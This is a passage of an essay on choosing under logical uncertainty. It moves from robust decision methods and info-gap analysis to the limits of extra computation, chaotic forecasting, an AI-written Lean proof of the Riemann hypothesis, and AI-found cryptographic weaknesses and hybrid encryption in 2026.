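Robust decision making, the scenario method of Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, reduces the number of futures to consider. In the carbon tax study, which Mogensen and Thorstad use to explain the method, the analysts also tested a combination of the tax and the subsidy. They varied the five parameters that mattered most across their 1,611 scenarios and fixed the others at average values. In each scenario they calculated how far each policy fell short of the best one. They found the combination could beat the tax alone if energy users had different preferences and either the technology brought increasing returns to scale or users could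 learn about it by adopting it.

Testing three policies in 1,611 scenarios takes 4,833 runs, however many combinations the full range contains. Sampling is what limits the number of runs, and averaging the results is as easy as finding the lowest. The robust rule only spares the analysts from justifying a weight for each scenario.

In return they give up any guarantee about scenarios they have not run. If they had drawn the 1,611 scenarios at random and a policy had failed in none of them, they could be 95 per cent confident that it would fail in less than about 0.2 per cent of scenarios drawn the same way. They can't infer this because they picked the scenarios with a search algorithm. Random sampling would have required a probability distribution, and the method is meant for cases where nobody can justify one.

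#### Info-gap analysis

Info-gap decision theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim founded, starts from a best guess and a target. It ranks options by how wrong the guess could be before they miss the target. Suppose the reasoner's best guess is that the program outputs 1 with probability 0.7, and it wants an expected value of at least r. A is worth 200p − 100, so it meets the target as long as p is at least (r + 100)/200. The error it can tolerate is therefore

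0.7 − (r + 100)/200.

The table adds an option C, which pays 60 if the program outputs 1 and loses 20 otherwise.

| Required expected value | Error A can tolerate | Error B can tolerate | Error C can tolerate | Info-gap choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.175 | Any | 0.3875 | B |
| 20 | 0.1 | Misses the target | 0.2 | C |
| 38 | 0.01 | Misses the target | Misses the target | A |

A has the highest expected value at the best guess in every row, at 40 compared with 36 for C and 10 for B. The info-gap choice depends on the minimum value the reasoner will accept.

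Ben-Haim (2018), in *Positivism and Its Limitations for Strategic Intelligence*, applies the same question to the surprise attack on American forces in Vietnam during the Tet holiday of 1968. American analysts had plenty of evidence of unusual military preparations, but they interpreted it on the assumption that the North Vietnamese would never fight during a sacred holiday. Without that one assumption, a major offensive would have looked possible, perhaps even plausible, so their assessment could tolerate very little error. Ben-Haim admits that hindsight helps. A reasoner with a deadline could make a similar check by asking whether dropping any one unproved assumption would reverse its decision.

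The method doesn't need a probability distribution, and in the table it takes only a few subtractions. But in harder problems, finding the smallest error that makes an option fail means searching for a worst case near the best guess. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that info-gap is just a form of maxmin. Ben-Haim replies that maxmin needs a limit on how bad things can get, whereas info-gap can be useful when nobody knows that limit.

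Sniedovich's other, more damaging objection is that info-gap considers larger and larger errors around a best guess, which may be far from the truth under severe uncertainty. Suppose the best guess for a quantity is 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. One option fails only if the quantity is between 75 and 76, while another fails whenever it is below 60. The first can tolerate an error of 5 and the second an error of 10, so info-gap ranks the second higher, although it fails over most of the scale.

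#### Counting the models in which an option does well enough

Mogensen and Thorstad defend a version of robust satisficing that uses the whole credal set and picks the option that is good enough under the largest share of its distributions. They object that maxmin makes the choice depend only on the most pessimistic distribution, and that maximality can permit an option because it does better under a single distribution.

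If the reasoner weights every probability from 0.4 to 0.8 equally and requires an expected value of at least 5, A is good enough whenever p is at least 0.525, which is about 69 per cent of the range. B is always good enough, so the rule selects B. If the requirement is 20, A is good enough for half the range and B never is, so the rule selects A.

Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to approval voting, in which people can vote for every candidate they find acceptable. In the 1960s, the management scientist Martin Starr proposed an alternative rule, which is to choose the option that is best under the most distributions. That resembles an election in which everyone votes only for their favourite. Suppose 40 per cent of voters favour a carbon tax alone and 60 per cent favour combining it with a subsidy. If the ballot lists two slightly different combinations and their supporters split evenly,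 the tax alone wins with 40 per cent against 30 for each combination. With approval voting, supporters of one combination would probably approve of the other too. Vote-splitting matters here because a reasoner can divide almost any plan into slightly different versions.

The protection works only if the target is fixed. RAND's analysts usually call an option good enough if it is not too much worse than the best available, so adding a new option can change which existing options qualify. Mogensen and Thorstad recommend a fixed target, especially where the aim is to avoid catastrophe. They leave open whether some other voting rule would be even better.

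A reasoner can estimate a share by sampling, so this rule often takes less computation than maxmin. But it doesn't account for how badly an option does when it misses the target. An option that is good enough under 99 per cent of the distributions and ruinous under the rest ranks above one that is good enough under 98 per cent and never does much harm.

Talking about shares of the set also requires a way to measure its parts, and such a measure looks like a probability distribution over distributions. If it is one, the averaging argument yields a single probability. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the measure need not be a probability distribution, because the members of a credal set need not be rival candidates for the one correct distribution. They find this reply less convincing for sets of possible futures, since exactly one future will happen. The reply is also weak if the reasoner's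 set consists of a program's possible outputs, since the program has exactly one output.

### A standard of choice or a cheap procedure

Mogensen and Thorstad distinguish a standard, which determines whether a choice is right, from a procedure, which people follow to choose. A person might accept expected value as the standard and still do better by following a simple rule than by trying to calculate expected values.

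In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose that when uncertainty is severe, the rational choice is the option that produces a good enough outcome in the widest range of circumstances. They call this robust satisficing.

*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* instead defends robust decision making, info-gap and similar methods as procedures. These methods leave out much relevant information. Info-gap, for instance, identifies how large an error an option can tolerate but not how bad the result would be if the error were larger. Leaving information out saves effort, which is useful in a procedure but not in a standard, because nobody has to carry out a standard.

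On this reading, a robust method can be the right choice because it does well in expected value. Building a Bayesian model detailed enough to do as well might cost far more than an organisation can afford. A complicated model can also fit accidental features of sparse data and forecast worse than a simple one. For example, investors who divide their money equally among the available kinds of assets sometimes do well compared with those who use elaborate strategies. But robust methods are not especially cheap. They often require mathematical modelling, simulations and consultation with experts, so they suit high-stakes decisions.

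A shortage of computing power is a reason to use robust rules as procedures, but it does not show that they are the right standard. If maxmin were the right standard, it would also be right for a reasoner with unlimited computing power, and the amount of computation it requires would be irrelevant. A reasoner that uses a robust rule to save computation needs some other standard, such as expected value, to judge whether the saving justifies the worse choices. Exact maxmin is often a poor procedure by such a standard, since in large problems it can take more computation than averaging.

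Whether a rule that takes less computation does well is partly an empirical question. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody has yet seen the long-run results of decisions made with these methods, so they think the case for robust satisficing in long-term policy has to rest on intuitions about what makes a choice good. A machine that bets on programs could gather better evidence by applying several rules to thousands of programs, running the programs later and comparing the earnings. It could not do this for a plan whose results take a century to appear.

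## Whether the uncertainty shrinks as a reasoner grows more powerful

A reasoner that finished more of its calculations would have less need for rules about unfinished ones. Extra hardware helps less than one might expect with the hardest calculations. A new idea can help far more, but nobody can plan when it will come.

### What ten times the computation adds

Extra computing power barely extends an exhaustive search. A search over n bits takes 2^n steps, so a reasoner with ten times the steps can cover only log₂ 10, or about 3.3, more bits. Nearly all the benefit comes from the last tenfold increase. In the earlier example of a generator with a 128-bit seed, a reasoner that can test a fraction f of the seeds guesses the next bit correctly with probability 1/2 + f/2. If it can test one seed in a million at first, five tenfold increases in computing power let it test one in ten, which raises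 its chance of being right from about 0.5 to 0.55. A sixth lets it test every seed and predict the bit with certainty.

Other calculations give better returns.

| Task | Steps needed | Effect of ten times the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Searching all strings of n bits | 2^n | 3.3 more bits |
| Estimating an average by sampling, to within an error of ε | In proportion to 1/ε² | An error about 3.2 times smaller |
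| Solving a problem of size n with an n³ algorithm | n³ | Problems about 2.2 times larger |
| Finding the nth digit of π with known methods | At least about n | A digit at most about ten times further along |

Genewein and colleagues think that as computation grows exponentially, AI abilities could grow at a steady rate, exponentially, or anywhere in between. Growth would be steady if each new ability takes a fixed multiple of the computation that the last one took, and exponential if abilities grow in proportion to computation. Their estimate that effective computation grows tenfold a year already includes a good deal of human ingenuity. They multiply 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms, then round down from 11.25.

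### Forecasting a chaotic system

Better measurements have the same kind of diminishing return when the system is chaotic. By the formula that Ganguly uses, a forecast that starts with an error of ε stays within a tolerance of δ for a time of about

T = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε).

Replacing ε with ε/10 adds ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to T. The quantity 1/λ is the Lyapunov time, the time an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Ten times the accuracy therefore extends the forecast by about 2.3 Lyapunov times, however long it was originally.

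Even a simple chaotic system can leave uncertainty that a faster computer could not remove. One such system starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). Small errors double at each step on average. If the starting x is a measured quantity, accurate to one part in a million, the forecast is worthless after about 20 steps on any computer. This uncertainty is empirical, and only a better instrument can reduce it.

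Now suppose that x starts at exactly 0.3. The rule then determines every later value and nothing is left to measure, so any remaining uncertainty is logical. An ordinary computer's forecast still fails after about 50 steps, because the computer rounds each number to about 53 binary digits and the rounding errors also double at each step. A computer that works with a little over 1,000 binary digits can forecast 1,000 steps. Forecasting ten times further requires ten times as many steps on numbers ten times as long, which takes about 1,000 times the work with ordinary long multiplication. By contrast, when the starting value has to be measured, measuring it 1,000 times more accurately extends the forecast by only ten steps.

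A weather forecast involves both kinds of error. A superintelligence could use a finer grid and round less, but it would still depend on thermometers and satellites for its starting data. It might still learn how often storms occur, as with the large climate model discussed earlier. The shadowing lemma, which Ganguly mentions, helps explain this. In some chaotic systems, a computed path that has drifted from the true path for its starting point can still stay close to the true path from a slightly different starting point.

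### What one proof can settle

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely linked to the prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, all the function's zeros lie on a single line in the plane of complex numbers, apart from a well-understood set of exceptions. Anyone can test it by calculating zeros one after another.

In November 2026 one project did this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It covered the roughly 248 million zeros up to a height of 10^8. The work took over 240,000 hours of processor time, according to project figures quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon. Going ten times higher would require checking more than ten times as many zeros, and checking zeros up to any finite height would not prove the hypothesis.

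About a week later, on 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof that covers every zero, in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. By then experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several independent programs had accepted the proof.

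Once someone has found a proof, checking it can be quick. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. A weaker reasoner can therefore use a stronger one's discovery without trusting whoever made it.

The reasoner does have to trust the proof checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean's users run several checkers, hoping that a bug in one will not be in the others. In 2026 AI models became good at finding such bugs, which led to a short spike of discoveries. Breitner had by then written a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is sound. The remaining doubt about the Riemann hypothesis is too small to affect any ordinary decision.

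The proof also settled questions that mathematicians had already reduced to the hypothesis. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that, if it is true, a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is wrong by less than

√x ln x / 8π

for every x from 2,657 upwards. For x = 10^40 the estimate is about 1.1 × 10^38 and the error is below 3.7 × 10^20, so the estimate is accurate to about 17 digits. Nobody could count those primes one by one. Schoenfeld's bound held only conditionally until November, and now it holds outright, along with many other results that rested on the same assumption.

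A reasoner can plan for 3.3 more bits but not for a proof like this, because before 2026 nobody could have calculated how much work the hypothesis would take or whether a proof existed. New ideas can also reduce confidence, as the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis did for many results about hard problems. No new idea will produce a program that solves the halting problem.

### Trust in encryption

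Whether a cipher has a fast attack is largely a mathematical question. The cipher's definition is usually public, and it determines how well any attacking program would do against a randomly chosen key. Stolen keys and faulty software can still expose secrets, and those risks are empirical. But someone who trusts the cipher itself is making a judgement under logical uncertainty, because the security of the ciphers in everyday use depends on unproved assumptions, such as the existence of one-way functions.

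In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had helped researchers find better attacks on two algorithms. One attack significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other works on a version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, with fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard version. Neither affected any system in use. According to Human Progress' *AI model finds new flaws in weakened encryption*, Anthropic estimated that the AES attack was 200 to 1,000 times faster than earlier human work. That speedup reduces the search by about 8 to 10 bits, equivalent to two to three years of growth in computing power at the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate.

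Some attacks are easier to confirm than others. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can run the attack on a weakened HAWK and see whether it recovers the keys within a few hours. A theoretical speed-up can't be tested this way. A Lean proof can help, but experts still have to check that the theorem is stated correctly.

#### The findings of December 2026

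Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported more serious findings in a joint statement on 5 December. Each said that, while testing unreleased models, it had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and, in the companies' words, "have always existed". They do not affect the new American post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers, and they are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than previously planned.

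The American government had responded three days earlier. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA still urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move at once, because adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. In its guidance, the NSA lists several methods to remove but does not say that anyone has broken them, and suggests that 3,072-bit RSA, a larger version of an established scheme, may serve as a stopgap. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, reports that eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster move.

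Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use. He too saw no immediate threat, and the NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems.

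Outsiders then had to act on an incomplete report of a mathematical fact. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Someone with enough time and skill could in principle find the weaknesses from the algorithms' public definitions, but everyone else had to rely on what they were told.

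#### What survival shows

Anthropic and OpenAI observe that people come to trust a cipher after repeated attempts to break it fail. How much trust is justified depends on who made the attempts. Suppose a reasoner starts with a credence of 0.4 that a new cipher has a fast attack human experts could find, 0.1 that it has only fast attacks beyond them, and 0.5 that it has no fast attack. If there is an attack humans could find, each year of study has a 10 per cent chance of uncovering it. The table shows the reasoner's credences over 20 years in which nobody finds an attack, and then after a study by an AI that also finds none, but would have had a 0.9 probability of finding one if it existed.

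| | At the start | After 20 years of human study | After the AI also finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack humans could find | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Only attacks beyond humans | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| No fast attack | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.97 |

After people had tried and failed for twenty years to break the cipher, it looked safer overall, but an attack too hard for humans to find looked slightly more likely. A user who expects attackers to have powerful AI should worry most about such an attack. If the AI also fails to break the cipher, the user can be much more confident than before that it is secure.

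Green hopes for this outcome. In a passage that Willison (2026) reposted, he argues that AI has become good at breaking ciphers at the best possible time, because the world is still choosing its new ones. In the best case, people will gain real confidence in the hard problems that survive. In the two worse cases he considers, AI undermines all the hard problems, or the world turns out to be what the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo called Minicrypt, where one-way functions exist but strangers have no secure way to agree on a key in public.

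### Hybrid encryption

A user who does not know which of two encryption schemes to trust can use both. Two computers normally start private communication by agreeing on a secret key. In hybrid encryption, they agree on two keys, each using a different scheme, and combine them into one. A simple way to do this is to set each bit of the final key to 1 if the corresponding bits of the two keys differ and to 0 if they match. An attacker who has broken one scheme and knows that its bit is 1 still cannot tell what the final bit is, because the other key's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The hybrid is therefore secure as long as either scheme is, provided that the software combines the keys correctly.

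Suppose the two schemes have a 0.1 and a 0.2 chance of failing. If their failures are independent, the hybrid has a 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 chance of failing. Otherwise, its chance of failing depends on how often the schemes fail together.

| How the failures are related | Chance that the hybrid fails |
|---|---|
| The schemes never both fail | 0 |
| The failures are independent | 0.02 |
| One discovery, with a chance of 0.05, would break both, and the failures are otherwise independent | About 0.058 |
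| The better scheme fails only when the other does too | 0.1 |

Even in the last row, the hybrid is as safe as the better scheme alone. A user who assigns no probabilities can reach a similar conclusion by checking each case. The hybrid is safe unless both schemes have fast attacks, and in that case a single scheme would have failed too. If we ignore the hybrid's overhead, neither expected value nor any of the robust rules ever ranks a single scheme above it.

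Once the hybrid costs something, the rules lead to different choices. Suppose a breach costs 100 and the user knows each scheme's chance of failure but not how the failures are related. Using the better scheme alone has an expected loss of 10. If the failures are independent, the hybrid reduces that loss to 2, so the extra protection is worth up to 8. With the shared discovery in the table, it is worth only about 4. Under minimax regret, over all the possible relations, the user would pay up to 5. Under maxmin, the user would pay nothing, because in the worst case the schemes fail together and the hybrid adds no protection. In practice, the hybrid needs only a little more computing and data for each connection, which is small compared with the loss from most breaches.

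The assumption that attacks on the old and new schemes are independent is doubtful. Anthropic and OpenAI note that the new standards rely on different mathematics from the weakened systems and do not share their flaws, though on 30 November Anthropic had published other AI-assisted work that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company sees no risk to security today. Matishak and Martin add that the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices, the objects behind those standards, has fallen. Within a week, AI's improvement at this kind of mathematics had given people reason to trust both the old and new schemes less. A reasoner that learns this should raise its credence in attacks on both schemes together, even if the attacks would have nothing in common.

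Officials also recommend being able to replace an algorithm quickly, which they call cryptographic agility. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) treats agility as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm. Agility doesn't require estimating how likely each cipher is to be broken, since users only have to react once someone finds an attack. It protects future messages but not those an adversary has already stored, whereas a hybrid protects today's messages even if one of its schemes is later broken.

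### A superintelligence and the questions it would face

If the list of questions stayed fixed, a reasoner would become steadily less uncertain as it grew more powerful. It could keep every proof it found, and each increase in speed or insight would let it answer more of the questions.

A powerful reasoner can also choose what to depend on. If it cannot forecast how a complicated program will behave, it can write a simpler one and prove that it works. Engineers do the same when they build a bridge from standard beams because they can calculate how those beams will behave. A more capable reasoner has more such alternatives, so it could choose to avoid some of its logical uncertainty.

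But the list of questions would not stay fixed. Suppose a reasoner that can perform 10^30 steps a day runs a thousand programs that each use 10^27. If no shortcut exists, finding out exactly what they will do tomorrow takes all 10^30 steps, leaving none to run them. If its hardware becomes ten times faster and it gives each program ten times the steps, it is in the same position as before. It could keep its programs small and predictable, but they would do less work, and a competitor might not be so careful. Genewein and colleagues expect similar pressure in computer security, where cheaper AI gives both attackers and defenders a reason to use much more of it.

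Rivals also add uncertainty, because hiding something can take far less computation than finding it. Moving from a 128-bit AES key to a 256-bit one raises the number of scrambling rounds from 10 to 14, so the user does about 40 per cent more work. An attacker who tries every key has to do about 3 × 10^38 times as much. If the attacker's computing power grew tenfold a year, it would take nearly 39 years to make up the difference. Even a fairly weak rival could therefore keep its encrypted plans secret, unless the superintelligence found a much better attack than trying keys.

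If it did find one, the balance would change suddenly. A reasoner far ahead of everyone else might also simulate weaker rivals well enough to predict them without reading their messages. It could not simulate rivals of about its own power this well, because their behaviour is too complex for it to include among its hypotheses.

Genewein and colleagues think AI that improves AI research could speed progress up, but they do not expect growth to continue without limit, because in finite systems such growth usually slows and follows an S-shaped curve. They also say that even AI far beyond the human level might be unable to cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate. Better prediction would remove only some of these limits on what AI could achieve. A reasoner that knew exactly how to restore the climate might still lack the energy or the political support.

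A more powerful reasoner would also have more finished calculations to check its probabilities against. But these are a biased sample, because they include only programs short enough for it to finish. Probabilities that are accurate for those programs may be inaccurate for longer ones.

The reasoner could test how reliable its odds are each time its power increased. Before the increase, it would record odds for the results of calculations just out of reach. It would then finish those calculations with its new hardware and compare the odds with the results. If the odds proved reliable through several increases, that would be some evidence that they would be reliable at the next. The evidence would be strong for remote digits of π but weak for a new kind of world model, because the earlier tests would not have included anything like it.
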